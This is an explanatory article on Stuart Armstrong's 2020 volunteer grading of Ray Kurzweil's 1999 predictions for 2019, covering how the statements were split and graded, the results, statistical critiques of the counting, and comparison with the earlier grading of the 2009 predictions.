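# Stuart Armstrong's crowdsourced grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

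## The predictions and how volunteers graded them

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and computer scientist, best known for his forecasts of technological change. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted what the world would look like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In spring 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, split the description of 2019 into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". About half of the grades were "False", and about a quarter were "True" or "Weakly True". Armstrong had published a smaller exercise of the same kind in 2013, on the predictions for 2009.

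### Kurzweil and his 2019 chapter

Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, began as an inventor. In 1976 he unveiled a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, and in 1984 his music company released a synthesizer meant to sound like a grand piano. He has worked at Google since 2012. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he was also becoming an adviser to Subsense, a company trying to link brains to computers with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose.

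Kurzweil based his forecasts on the idea that technology improves exponentially and that the doublings come faster over time. By his figures, computers doubled in speed every three years at the start of the twentieth century and every year by its end. He estimated that the human brain was about a million times more complex than the most advanced computers of the late 1990s. Doubling every year for twenty years gives a factor of about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576), which fits his prediction that machines would match the brain's memory and speed around 2020.

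Chapter Ten of the book, titled "2019", is written in the present tense, as if from that year, under ten headings from "The Computer Itself" to "Philosophy". In Kurzweil's 2019, keyboards are rare and people talk and gesture to their computers. Simulated teachers do most of the teaching. Nearly all roads have automated driving systems, household robots are everywhere, and life expectancy has passed one hundred. Some claims are more cautious. Retinal implants exist, but only a small share of blind people use them, and no computer has yet passed a valid Turing test, which requires a machine to convince a judge in conversation that it is human.

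Every claim in the chapter has the same date, which makes it much easier to check than most futurism, but the wording is less precise. A few claims include numbers. For example, Kurzweil writes that a computing device costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars matches the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second (his table of contents gives $1,000). Most of the others depend on words like "routinely", "widely" and "ubiquitous", so a grader has to decide how many users make a technology routine.

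### Why Armstrong wanted other people to do the grading

Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher, according to his OECD.AI profile. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects, and his research subjects included AI forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed tools for judging such forecasts and tried them on five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's book.

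When Armstrong recruited volunteers for the 2013 grading, he explained in *Checking Kurzweil's track record* (2012) why he wanted an outside check. He argued that people who want to know about future AI have little to rely on except expert opinion, which is not very good on this subject. If a few experts do stand out, he wrote, "there is nothing better than a track record" for finding them. Kurzweil was a good subject because some of his predicted dates had already passed, and his hits and misses on those would help readers decide how much weight to give his later predictions.

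Armstrong had by then graded a small random sample of the predictions himself, but he thought this wasn't enough because readers had no reason to trust one person's opinion. He trusted Kurzweil's own grades even less. Kurzweil had published a long review of his predictions, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), but when a reader suggested using material from Kurzweil's website, Armstrong answered that "self-assessment isn't a good idea". A forecaster who grades himself knows what he meant, but he also has an incentive to interpret his predictions generously.

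### Cutting the chapter into statements

Armstrong posted the call for volunteers on 2 April 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The 2019 chapter was split into 105 statements for grading, numbered in the order of the book. A statement is usually one sentence, though statement 1 combines the chapter's first two.

In the opening pages, for example, Kurzweil moves from computer hardware to the anatomy of the brain within a few lines. Armstrong split this passage into statements 16 to 20.

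| Statement | Kurzweil's claim about 2019 | What has to hold for it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Electronic devices have "fully replaced" rotating memories and other electromechanical computing devices | No spinning hard disks left in use, if "fully" means fully |
| 17 | Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are "a prevalent form of computing circuitry" | Chips built from tiny carbon tubes are common |
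| 18 | Most computing work goes to massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms | These two kinds of program use over half of all computing |
| 19 | Scanning has brought "significant progress" in reverse engineering the brain | Some notable advance, of no stated size |
| 20 | It is "now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions, each wired in its own way | Scientists agree on this |

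Statements 16 to 18 are bold. In 1999 computers stored their data on spinning disks, and nanotube circuits were a laboratory idea. Neural nets (programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells) and genetic algorithms (which breed solutions by mutation and selection) each used a tiny part of the world's computing. Statement 19 is much easier to fulfil. Statement 20 is hardly a forecast, and one reader of the results called it "a blindingly obvious fact". The reader pointed out that anatomists have told the cerebrum from the cerebellum since antiquity, and that scientists have broadly agreed for at least a century that different brain regions do different jobs. On this reading, Kurzweil included the sentence to set up the chapter's next claims, about engineers applying the brain's algorithms to machines.

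Armstrong replied that he had not judged whether a sentence was plausible or trivial, and had extracted everything that Kurzweil had phrased as a prediction. There is a good case for this policy, because an organiser who drops the easy statements has to decide which ones were easy twenty years later, knowing how things turned out, and those decisions can change the score a lot. The drawback is that some statements test nothing. One such statement is less than 1% of the total, so the effect on the score depends on how many of the other 104 also test nothing.

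Splitting the predictions by sentence also lets one idea count many times. People in Kurzweil's 2019 wear "direct-eye" displays, which are glasses or contact lenses that project images onto the retina. They read documents on them, deaf people use them to follow speech, and phone calls send three-dimensional images to them. If the displays never catch on, each of those claims counts as a separate miss, though Kurzweil arguably made only one mistake.

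### The instructions

The instructions went up within about a week of the call. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) Armstrong asked each volunteer, or assessor, to leave a name or pseudonym and an email address. He then sent back a file with all 105 statements in random order. The assessor worked down the file from the top, typed a grade beside each statement and returned it. The grades were:

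- 1: True
- 2: Weakly True
- 3: Cannot Decide
- 4: Weakly False
- 5: False

Armstrong asked each volunteer to grade at least ten statements and did not ask for evidence or written reasons. The low minimum is one reason the shuffling matters. If the statements had stayed in the book's order, a volunteer who stopped after ten would have graded only claims about computers and displays, and the grades for the sections on health and philosophy would have come from the most patient volunteers.

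Shuffling also separated statements from their context. Statement 63, for instance, is "it is often the preferred mode of interaction", which nobody can grade without knowing that "it" is touch-based virtual reality, mainly for sex. Armstrong therefore put some context in square brackets at the start of such statements and told assessors to ignore the brackets when judging accuracy. He also supplied the full list in its original order for anyone who needed more context.

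Even so, some statements stayed obscure. One volunteer could not understand statement 86, which says it is sometimes hard to tell who is "productively" engaged and who is not. The volunteer asked under Armstrong's instructions whether this meant telling employees who are working from those who are shirking, and the answer was "That's how I'd read it." But Kurzweil seems to mean that the line between having productive work and not having it has blurred, because he had just written that a growing part of most jobs consists of the employee's own learning. Mistakes like this probably do not cancel out. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong's account of the earlier results, observed that most randomly generated predictions are false, so misunderstanding a forecaster tends to lower the score.

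Assessors could also have misread the scale, on which 1 means "True" and 5 means "False". One reader of the instructions bet that somebody would get this backwards. Armstrong said he would look for statements with near consensus and check whether anyone systematically disagreed with the majority on them. In the finished data, five statements received a 5 from every assessor who graded them, so nobody who completed the whole list can have reversed the scale throughout.

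Armstrong told assessors to grade only accuracy and ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. In his example, "people will breathe oxygen" counts as true. The total therefore measures how much of Kurzweil's description matched the world, but it cannot by itself show how much skill the correct predictions required. Assessors also had to hold predictions to their stated dates. In another of Armstrong's examples, a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, while "around 2018" would make it true or weakly true. The title of Kurzweil's chapter doesn't say "around", so a technology that arrived in 2022 was a miss, or at best a near miss.

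The predictions were judged against the world of 2019. By April 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic had moved much of the world's teaching and office work online, roughly as Kurzweil had predicted. Armstrong admitted that he had hesitated over which year to use, but he chose 2019 because it was the date in the book and nobody yet knew which of the changes would last. One reader remarked that the predictions about remote learning suffered from being a year early. Another thought they would have failed even if judged in 2020, because Kurzweil had described a normal state of affairs and the lockdowns were an emergency.

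Armstrong asked assessors to use their "intuitive assessment of Kurzweil's words" when the wording was unclear. For example, "The majority of 'meetings' do not require physical proximity" was arguably true in 2019 if read literally, since video calls could have replaced most meetings. If Kurzweil meant that most meetings actually took place at a distance, it was false. Had Armstrong settled such cases in advance, all 34 assessors would have been applying his interpretation, and the exercise was meant to avoid relying on one person's opinion. Assessors who disagree about a statement may therefore disagree about the world in 2019 or only about what Kurzweil meant. A commenter on *Checking Kurzweil's track record* anticipated this problem in 2012, expecting that most of the work would be interpreting words like "ubiquitous" and "most" and that factual errors would be a smaller worry.

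### Who took part

Armstrong made a last appeal for volunteers on 22 April and published the results on 6 May 2020. Of the 46 volunteers with valid email addresses, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded all 105 statements.

The 34 assessors gave 3,078 grades, about 86% of the 3,570 they would have given if everyone had graded all 105 statements. The 24 assessors who graded every statement gave 2,520 of these. The other ten gave 558, or about 56 each, well above the minimum. Each statement received at least 24 grades, and the average was about 29.

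Armstrong changed five of the 3,078 entries from question marks to 3, "Cannot Decide". Four assessors had skipped some statements instead of working straight down the list. This could have distorted the results if they skipped the statements they found hard, but excluding these assessors changed nothing to two significant figures, so Armstrong kept them in.

The make-up of the group is harder to correct for. The volunteers read a forum about AI and offered to spend an evening or more grading old predictions. Several of those whom Armstrong thanked by name, among them Zvi Mowshowitz, Jaime Sevilla and Daniel Kokotajlo, write about AI or forecasting themselves. The volunteers also knew whose predictions they were grading. Armstrong had defended this in *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, arguing that Kurzweil was so famous that few people who followed technology would not know his predictions.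 Several readers doubted this, and one proposed hiring strangers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Armstrong thought that people who looked up the answers would soon find out about Kurzweil anyway. One volunteer for the earlier grading disclosed in advance that he thought another of Kurzweil's books "utterly, comprehensively wrongheaded" and expected few of the predictions to come true, so the risk of bias was real. The title of Armstrong's 2020 call for volunteers included Kurzweil's name.

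## What the graders found and how the counting changes it

### The overall result

Of the 3,078 grades, 52% were "False", 15% "Weakly False", 12% "Weakly True", 12% "True" and 10% "Cannot Decide". (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Armstrong published these shares as a chart in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), and people who copied the numbers from it disagree slightly. *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, a June 2020 news item on Slashdot, gives 52% for "False", while a LessWrong reader put it at 50%. The higher figure is probably right, because Armstrong wrote that "more than half" were strongly wrong.

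Treating the grades as numbers from 1 to 5 gives an average of about 3.8, close to "Weakly False". This average describes the results poorly, because only 15% of the grades were "Weakly False". Before looking at the chart, one reader wrote down a guess of 20–25% "Weakly False" and 35–45% "False". After seeing it, the reader noticed that the four grades other than "False" were almost equally common, and proposed a simple model in which most predictions were totally false and the rest could land anywhere on the scale. If Kurzweil had usually exaggerated only a little, "Weakly False" should have been much more common. The pooled grades can't confirm this model, because disagreement between assessors about a single prediction would also spread grades across the scale.

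### Where the assessors agreed and disagreed

Armstrong calculated the mean score and standard deviation for each statement to separate disagreement from falsehood. If four assessors grade a statement 4, 4, 5 and 5, the mean score is 18/4 = 4.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every grade in this example is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

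A mean score of 3 can come from graders who are all undecided or from graders who flatly contradict each other. Four grades of 3 have a standard deviation of 0, while grades of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of 2, the highest possible on this scale. Equal numbers of all five grades would give a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4.

The standard deviation of each statement's grades ranged from 0 to 1.7 across the 105 statements and averaged 0.97. Statement 1, which says that computers are largely invisible and embedded in everything from walls to bodies, was fairly typical at 0.84. Armstrong concluded that the assessors had "a medium tendency to agree". As a rough check, the pooled shares give a standard deviation of about 1.46 for all the grades together. Squaring the 0.97 average and this figure gives 0.94 and 2.13, so at least two-fifths of the variation in the grades came from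 people disagreeing about the same statement, and the rest came from some statements being truer than others.

The statements at the extremes were these:

| Statement | Kurzweil's claim about 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Phone calls routinely include sharp three-dimensional images, shown through direct-eye displays | "False" from every assessor |
| 55 | People can be fooled about whether someone is physically present or projected | "False" from every assessor |
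| 59 | An all-enveloping simulation of touch is widely available and fully convincing | "False" from every assessor |
| 62 | Touch technologies are popular for medical examinations and for sex | "False" from every assessor |
| 63 | People often prefer simulated touch even with a human partner nearby | "False" from every assessor |
| 83 | The human underclass "continues as an issue" | Truest, mean score 1.3 |
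| 82 | People protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, but databases record almost every move they make | Second truest, mean score 1.4 |
| 37 | Computing is everywhere, so a student without a computer rarely has a problem | Most disputed, standard deviation 1.7 |
| 16 | Electronic devices have fully replaced rotating memories | Second most disputed, standard deviation 1.6 |
| 20 | Scientists fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions | Most "Cannot Decide" grades, over 46% |

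All five unanimous failures are about simulating another person's presence or touch. Armstrong remarked that technologists always think virtual reality is imminent, much as Hollywood always thinks mass 3D is about to arrive. Statements 59, 62 and 63 fail because nobody has built a convincing simulation of touch. Each of the five statements had at least 24 assessors, and together they received between 120 and 170 "False" grades, roughly a tenth of the total in the exercise.

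No statement got "True" from every grader. The two that came closest are about social problems that technology has not solved, the underclass and privacy. Armstrong defended both. He argued that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, so it was not at all certain that an underclass would still be an issue twenty years later, and he called the privacy statement "truly non-trivial". Some Slashdot readers were less impressed with the underclass statement, and one pointed out that anybody can predict class struggle for any society at any time. The privacy statement deserves more credit because it predicted both that strong encryption would spread and that privacy would still be a problem. Someone who expected the encryption could easily have concluded that it would solve the privacy problem.

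Claims about how far computers had spread divided assessors most. Statement 37 had a standard deviation of 1.7, higher than an even spread over the five grades would produce, so many assessors must have chosen opposite ends of the scale. Armstrong suggested that they had different ideas of what "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" meant, or of who might find it an issue. An assessor thinking of a university in a rich country and one thinking of a village school could easily give opposite answers. He suspected that the word "fully" caused the disagreement over statement 16, although he himself considered the statement simply false. Many new laptops had no spinning hard disk by 2019, but data centres still used large numbers of them.

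Nearly half the assessors of Statement 20 could not decide on it, which is odd because it is so close to established fact. Armstrong suggested that "fully recognized" is ambiguous or that the sentence doesn't look much like a prediction. Either way, some of the "Cannot Decide" grades reflect trouble with the question and are weak evidence about 2019.

Predictions about simulated presence did worst and those about persistent social problems did best, but one reader who looked for a broader pattern didn't find much. The reader ran a principal component analysis, a method for finding a few hidden dimensions behind most of the variation in a table. If the assessors had differed mainly in how generous they were to Kurzweil, for example, one dimension would probably have stood out. The strongest explained only 14% of the variation, and the next three explained 11%, 9% and 8%. The grades still have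 some structure, because with 34 assessors there can be at most 34 dimensions, and an even split would give each about 3%. The reader thought some of the weaker dimensions might correspond to groups of related statements, such as those on virtual reality, but saw no dominant cluster and acknowledged a possible mistake with the software.

### Grades are not predictions

The 12% marked true in Armstrong's chart is a share of grades, not of predictions. Slashdot made a natural mistake when it told its readers that the assessors had "categorized just 12% of Kurzweil's predictions as true". Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, objected to counting this way in a long 2022 review of futurists' track records, writing that adding up all the grades produces "a nonsensical number that shouldn't be used for almost anything". He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation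 Open Philanthropy, who had relied on Armstrong's figures when he described Kurzweil's record as between "mediocre" and "fine".

The share of "True" grades doesn't determine how many statements the group considers true. Suppose 25 assessors grade 100 statements, and on each one three answer "True" and 22 answer "False". Then 12% of the grades are "True", but the group considers none of the statements true. Each has a mean score of 4.52, and "False" wins every vote by 22 to 3. If all 25 assessors instead answer "True" on 12 statements and "False" on the other 88, 12% of the grades are again "True", but the group considers 12 statements true.

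These two cases differ in standard deviation, which is 1.3 for every statement in the divided group and 0 in the unanimous one. The average in the 2020 grading was 0.97, so the graders disagreed far too much for anyone to read the pooled shares as shares of predictions.

Luu is right about this, but "nonsensical" goes too far. The pooled 12% is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen assessor would call a randomly chosen statement true, which is worth knowing. It also shows that the assessors as a group thought poorly of the predictions. Even if "Weakly True" counts as a success, unfavourable grades outnumber favourable ones by 67% to 24%.

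Luu argued that, on a strict reading, any grade below "True" means the prediction failed as written, so counting "Weakly True" as a success amounts to rounding up. A LessWrong user who replied thought this was technically correct but mostly beside the point. In the user's example, someone who predicts in 1960 that an unlikely event will happen in 2010 is wrong if it happens in 2011, but much less wrong than someone who predicted it for 1965 and is still waiting. The strict standard suits someone settling a bet, but it discards a lot of information that is useful to someone who wants to know roughly what the future will look like.

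### Counting statements instead

Luu averaged the scores for each statement and rounded the mean to the nearest grade. Only three of the 105 statements round to "True", with means of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.45. The fourth-best has a mean of 1.6 and rounds to "Weakly True", while 32 statements have means of 4.5 or more and round to "False". Luu therefore thought that bad arithmetic had turned an accuracy of perhaps 3% into 12%.

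However, the 3% figure also has a problem. A mean score can be close to 1 only if almost everybody answers "True", because there is no grade below 1 to offset the higher ones. For example, if 25 of 29 assessors (about the average number) answer "True" and four answer "False", the mean is (25 × 1 + 4 × 5)/29 = 1.55. The statement then rounds to "Weakly True", although 86% of the assessors called it true.

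The same thing happens at the other end of the scale. With 25 grades of 5 and four of 1, the mean is 4.45, which rounds to "Weakly False" even though nearly everyone called the statement false. Rounding the means therefore reduces both extremes, with "False" falling from 52% of the grades to 30% of the statements and "True" from 12% to 3%. The remaining 70 statements, two-thirds of the total, end up in the three middle categories, which received only 37% of the grades.

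Luu accepted that the median or the mode would also be defensible. The median is the middle grade when the grades are in order, and the mode is the most common grade. The LessWrong user who replied to Luu went back to Armstrong's spreadsheet and counted the true statements under several rules:

| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score under 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
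| Median of 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Mean score under 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Mode of 1 | 14 | 13% |

The user considered the 1.5 limit too strict because it gives outliers too much influence, and they may have read the statement differently or have their facts wrong. On a statement with 29 assessors, one person changing a 1 to a 5 raises the mean by about 0.14, which would push the third-best statement from 1.45 to 1.59 and off Luu's list. One careless grade has much less effect on a median or a mode, unless the vote is very close.

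A median of 1 requires at least half the assessors to answer "True", but a mode of 1 only requires "True" to be the most common of the five grades, which can happen with well under half the answers. On eight of the 14 statements in the last row, "True" was the most common answer but not a majority.

The mode also gives a result close to the pooled 12%. This rule assigns each statement its most common grade and ignores the rest. If 40% of the assessors answer "True" and no other grade gets as many votes, the statement counts as entirely true and the other 60% of its grades are ignored. If 20% answer "True" and "False" is the most common grade, those "True" grades are ignored. In the 2020 grading, these gains and losses in the count of "True" grades roughly cancelled out, but they don't have to. In the example with 25 divided assessors, 12% of the grades were "True", but the mode gives no true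 statements.

So the number of true predictions is between three and 14, depending on how much agreement a reader requires. Kurzweil's description of 2019 does poorly under all of these rules. A statement can only have a mean of 4.5 or more if at least half its assessors answered "False", so at least 32 statements failed by that standard. That is more than twice as many as succeeded under the most generous rule in the table.

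Statement 47, on cochlear implants, shows how much the choice of rule can matter for a single prediction. These devices restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, and Kurzweil predicted that they would be "very effective" and "widely used". The most common grade was "True", so the statement is among the 14. But many assessors gave it a 4 or a 5, and its mean was about 2.5, far outside the limit for the other rules. The user who did the recount blamed the wording, and also assessors who had not looked up how many people have implants. People will probably call implants widely used if they compare the number in 2019 with the number in 1999, but probably not if they compare it with the number of people who have serious hearing loss. Luu, who graded some of Kurzweil's predictions separately, marked this one correct but called it a safe bet, because it only required implant rates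 to keep rising slowly and steadily, as they already had been.

### Skipped statements and the choice of assessors

Luu had two further complaints, one about which statements each assessor graded and one about who the assessors were. The first was that some assessors skipped statements arbitrarily, although the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to start at the top and keep going. If people mostly skip the hard statements, the easy ones get more grades, which distorts the pooled shares.

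This could have happened, but the evidence suggests it made little difference. The 24 assessors who graded everything supplied 82% of the grades, and they gave every statement equal weight. If only 10% of their grades were "True", the other ten assessors would have needed 21% to bring the pooled share up to 12%. Six of those ten stopped early, which does little harm when the statements are in random order. Armstrong had found no real difference when he excluded the other four, who left gaps. The LessWrong user removed nine assessors with substantial gaps, and the counts of 3, 6, 8 and 14 did not change either.

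Luu also complained that Armstrong had recruited his assessors from LessWrong and its surrounding community. Luu argued that popular comments on such forums are often obviously wrong, so their members' votes don't deserve much trust. Luu's example from LessWrong was a comment on why so few cars have six doors, which said among other things that doors are expensive. Readers who tracked the comment down found that it had five upvotes, and one of those readers defended it at length. The comment is very weak evidence about 34 people who graded predictions on a different subject.

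The LessWrong user also pointed out that the assessors were not a random sample of people who write popular comments. Armstrong named 15 of them, nearly half the group, in his acknowledgements, and many have written enough in public for a sceptic to judge how carefully they think. This helps somewhat, but Armstrong anonymised the spreadsheet, so readers cannot see which grades each named assessor gave.

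Luu preferred the approach of Arb Research, a research consultancy that graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb checked the answers itself and offered a bounty to anyone who found a prediction with the wrong grade. Adding a bounty to the 2020 grading would have been cheap, and it might have settled statement 16, since anyone can show that hard disks were still on sale in 2019. It would have helped less with the predictions about student computers or cochlear implants, where the assessors could agree on every fact and still disagree about what "rarely" and "widely" mean.

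## Comparison with the predictions for 2009

### Kurzweil's own scores

Vague wording had already caused problems with Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which he began grading as soon as the year ended. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94%. Of the remaining six, he called three partly correct, two about ten years off, and one wrong, though he said that one was tongue-in-cheek.

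Kurzweil published a full review that October. By then he counted 147 predictions, more than before, in the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong, and he claimed 127 successes, or 86%. The number of predictions depends on who counts them, as Armstrong later divided the same chapter into 172 statements.

Kurzweil's high scores rest on generous readings. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct. His evidence included phones in shirt pockets, iPods worn on sleeves, and a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. A computer in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket in any ordinary sense. He also had better examples, such as a running shoe with a microprocessor in its sole, but a few such products don't show that embedded computers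 were common.

Kurzweil took a similar approach to his prediction that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech by 2009. He acknowledged that none were on sale as of June that year. Phone apps that translated speech came out over the following months, and he argued that he had only said "commonly used", not ubiquitous.

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, objected to this kind of defence in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil complained about critics who read him too literally, but he also relied on exact wording when it helped him. For instance, he had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the eye, and he defended the prediction by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. Rennie also checked the claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use and found that they were still a niche product.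 A 2008 market survey forecast that they would have only about 6% of the market for non-memory chips by 2015.

### Armstrong's sample of ten

In 2012 Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter, chose ten at random and graded them himself. He accepted anything that had come true by the end of 2011, because he felt Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a "ten years from 1999" format. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent. He could not classify the remaining one, which was about the economy and the underclass.

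Ten predictions are a small sample, so Armstrong used them to estimate a range of likely values for Kurzweil's overall hit rate. He at first treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the ten results. The average of the updated distribution was about 54%, and Kurzweil's own figure of 86% was in its 99th percentile. When Armstrong changed the two most debatable results to "true", 86% was still in the 94th percentile. He considered Kurzweil a good forecaster who was very overconfident about his own record.

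One reader graded the same ten paragraphs and put the success rate at 10–20%. The two graders disagreed less about the facts than about how to score a paragraph that was partly right. For example, Kurzweil predicted that cables would be disappearing and that components such as mice, printers and displays would communicate wirelessly. Armstrong's own office was full of cables, but wireless devices were spreading, so he graded the prediction weakly true. The reader graded it false because wired mice, printers and displays were still more common. The reader required every part of a paragraph to be right, and expected Kurzweil to score higher if each sentence were graded separately.

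### The 2013 grading

Armstrong used smaller units for the 2013 grading, which had 172 statements. He looked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about futurology. Eighteen people offered to help and nine returned grades, working through the statements in random order as the assessors did in 2020. They gave 531 grades, an average of 59 each. Olivia Schaefer graded all 172 statements, almost a third of the total. To check whether the busiest assessors had swayed the result, Armstrong gave each of the nine equal weight, and he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that this made very little difference.

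Each statement about 2009 received only about three grades, compared with about 29 in the 2020 assessment. Luu argued in *Futurist predictions* that this was too few for any meaningful aggregate. The objection is fair for single statements, since one eccentric grade out of three can change the verdict, but it matters less for the overall percentages, which combine all 531 grades. Luu also wrote that Armstrong had graded every statement, but by Armstrong's account Schaefer did.

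Malo Bourgon organised a parallel grading on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for completing tasks. The volunteers there chose which statements to grade and could add a second opinion next to somebody else's grade. They gave 204 grades and covered all but one of the statements. The pooled shares from the three groups were:

| | 2013 grading | Youtopia | 2020 grading |
|---|---|---|---|
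| Year predicted | 2009 | 2009 | 2019 |
| Grades | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
| True or Weakly True | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| False or Weakly False | 46% | 57% | 67% |
| "False" alone | 32% | 41% | 52% |

The two groups that graded the 2009 predictions differed by 12 percentage points in the share they graded true or weakly true. Armstrong gave the Youtopia results less weight because those volunteers had not worked in random order or independently of each other. But letting them choose which statements to grade can't have biased the selection much, because together they graded nearly all of them. The gap probably has more to do with who the graders were and how strictly they read Kurzweil.

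### Why the 2020 scores were lower

Kurzweil's share of favourable grades fell by 18 percentage points between the 2013 and 2020 gradings. His method makes some decline likely, because errors in an exponential forecast compound. If he expects computing power to double every year but it doubles every eighteen months, his forecast will be about ten times too high after ten years and about a hundred times too high after twenty.

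Kurzweil's hardware predictions show this kind of gap. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Luu accepted that this was technically true of peak speed, but considered peak speed a silly measure. For 2019, Kurzweil predicted 20 million billion calculations per second from a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and could perform 11 trillion, about 1/1,800 of the predicted speed. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) used Kurzweil's own data on the most cost-effective hardware and found that computing power per $1,000 in 2023 was about a hundredth of his forecast.

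But Armstrong also changed the rules between the two gradings, and the changes push in different directions:

| | 2013 grading | 2020 grading | Effect on the 2013 score relative to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | True by 2011 is good enough | Must be true in 2019 | Raises it |
| Unclear wording | Ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and give no benefit of the doubt | Use an intuitive reading | Probably lowers it |
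| Usefulness | Believing the prediction in 1999 must have given someone an advantage | No such test | Lowers it |
| Place | The United States, unless the text says otherwise | No default | Probably raises it |

The extra two years probably had the largest effect. In Armstrong's sample of ten, one of the five successes had missed 2009 and come true later. Kurzweil's own review put 12 of 147 predictions, or 8%, in the group he expected to come true within a year or two. Armstrong's sample was tiny and Kurzweil graded himself very generously, but both figures suggest that the later deadline added about eight to ten percentage points to the success rate. The same allowance in the 2020 grading would have let the pandemic's remote teaching and meetings count in Kurzweil's favour.

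The default location probably helped too, because new technology usually spreads earlier in the United States than in most of the world. An assessor deciding whether students had access to computers would give a much more favourable answer for American schools than for schools worldwide.

The stricter rules on wording in 2013 must have offset some of this. Armstrong told assessors that year not to call an ambiguous statement true just to be kind to the forecaster. He warned that hindsight makes a vague prediction seem to fit whatever happened, and gave the example "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it sounds like a prediction of the attacks on New York, but someone in 1999 could have read it in many other ways. The 2020 instructions had no such warning. No single group has graded the same statements under both sets of rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

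Subtracting ten points for the later deadline would reduce the 2013 result from 42% to 32%, still above the 24% for the 2019 predictions. The remaining eight-point gap is smaller than the gap between the two groups that graded the 2009 predictions, so different assessors could explain it. The share of "False" grades is better evidence of a real decline. It was 20 points higher than in the 2013 grading and 11 points higher than in the stricter Youtopia group's grading. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were probably worse than those for 2009, but the longer horizon may account for only about half of the 18-point fall.

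### Late or wrong?

Several readers of the 2020 results thought that Kurzweil was right about the technology but wrong about the dates, which would still make his predictions useful to some people. One reader considered two versions of this idea. If everything happens ten years later than Kurzweil predicted, his description of 2019 should be mostly true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long, the twenty years from 1999 become forty, and the description should be mostly true in 2039. The reader gave the first a probability of about 15% and the second about 25%, leaving about 60% for neither.

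Armstrong had passed on a suggestion that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were mostly correct by 2019. This would not help to choose between the two versions, because a ten-year delay and a doubling of the time from 1999 both move 2009 to 2019. The versions give different dates only for the later predictions.

It is also far from clear that the suggestion is true. *Halfway to the Singularity* treats it as a finding of the 2020 grading, but the assessors graded only the predictions for 2019. Some of the 2009 predictions had clearly become more accurate over time, such as the one the essay mentions, that most purchases of books, music and games would not involve a physical object. Others had not, and Luu wrote in 2022 that cables, for example, still hadn't come close to disappearing.

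Armstrong expected a mixture of right, premature and wrong predictions rather than a consistent delay. He noted that many of them seemed to be "once true, always true", because people rarely give up a technology after it has spread. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise as long as technology keeps advancing, but so should almost any technology forecaster's. A better result in 2029 would show that Kurzweil was simply ten years early only if most of the statements that failed in 2019 had come true.

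Kurzweil made his own argument for leniency in his 2010 review, writing that he had specified the predictions "by decades (not years)" and that his critics had usually thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. His example was his bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If none passes until 2033, he will lose the bet, but he thinks his vision of the future will still have been essentially correct.

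This is a reasonable defence against someone who said it would never happen, but it doesn't excuse a ten-year delay. Kurzweil himself, when he scored his predictions in January 2010, listed two as "about 10 years off" and didn't count them among his 102 successes. Rennie also pointed out that Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and that an inventor who used his dates to decide when to launch a product would need them to be right.

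### Some of the 2019 statements in late 2026

No systematic regrade of the 105 statements seems to have appeared since 2020. The closest is Luu's 2022 grading of Kurzweil's predictions for several target years, taken from a list on Wikipedia. Luu counted four of 59 as correct, or seven of 62 with some borderline cases included. There are also informal reviews, such as the personal essay *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*.

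A reader who revisited the 2013 results around 2020 thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. His predictions for 2019 still show this pattern as of late 2026.

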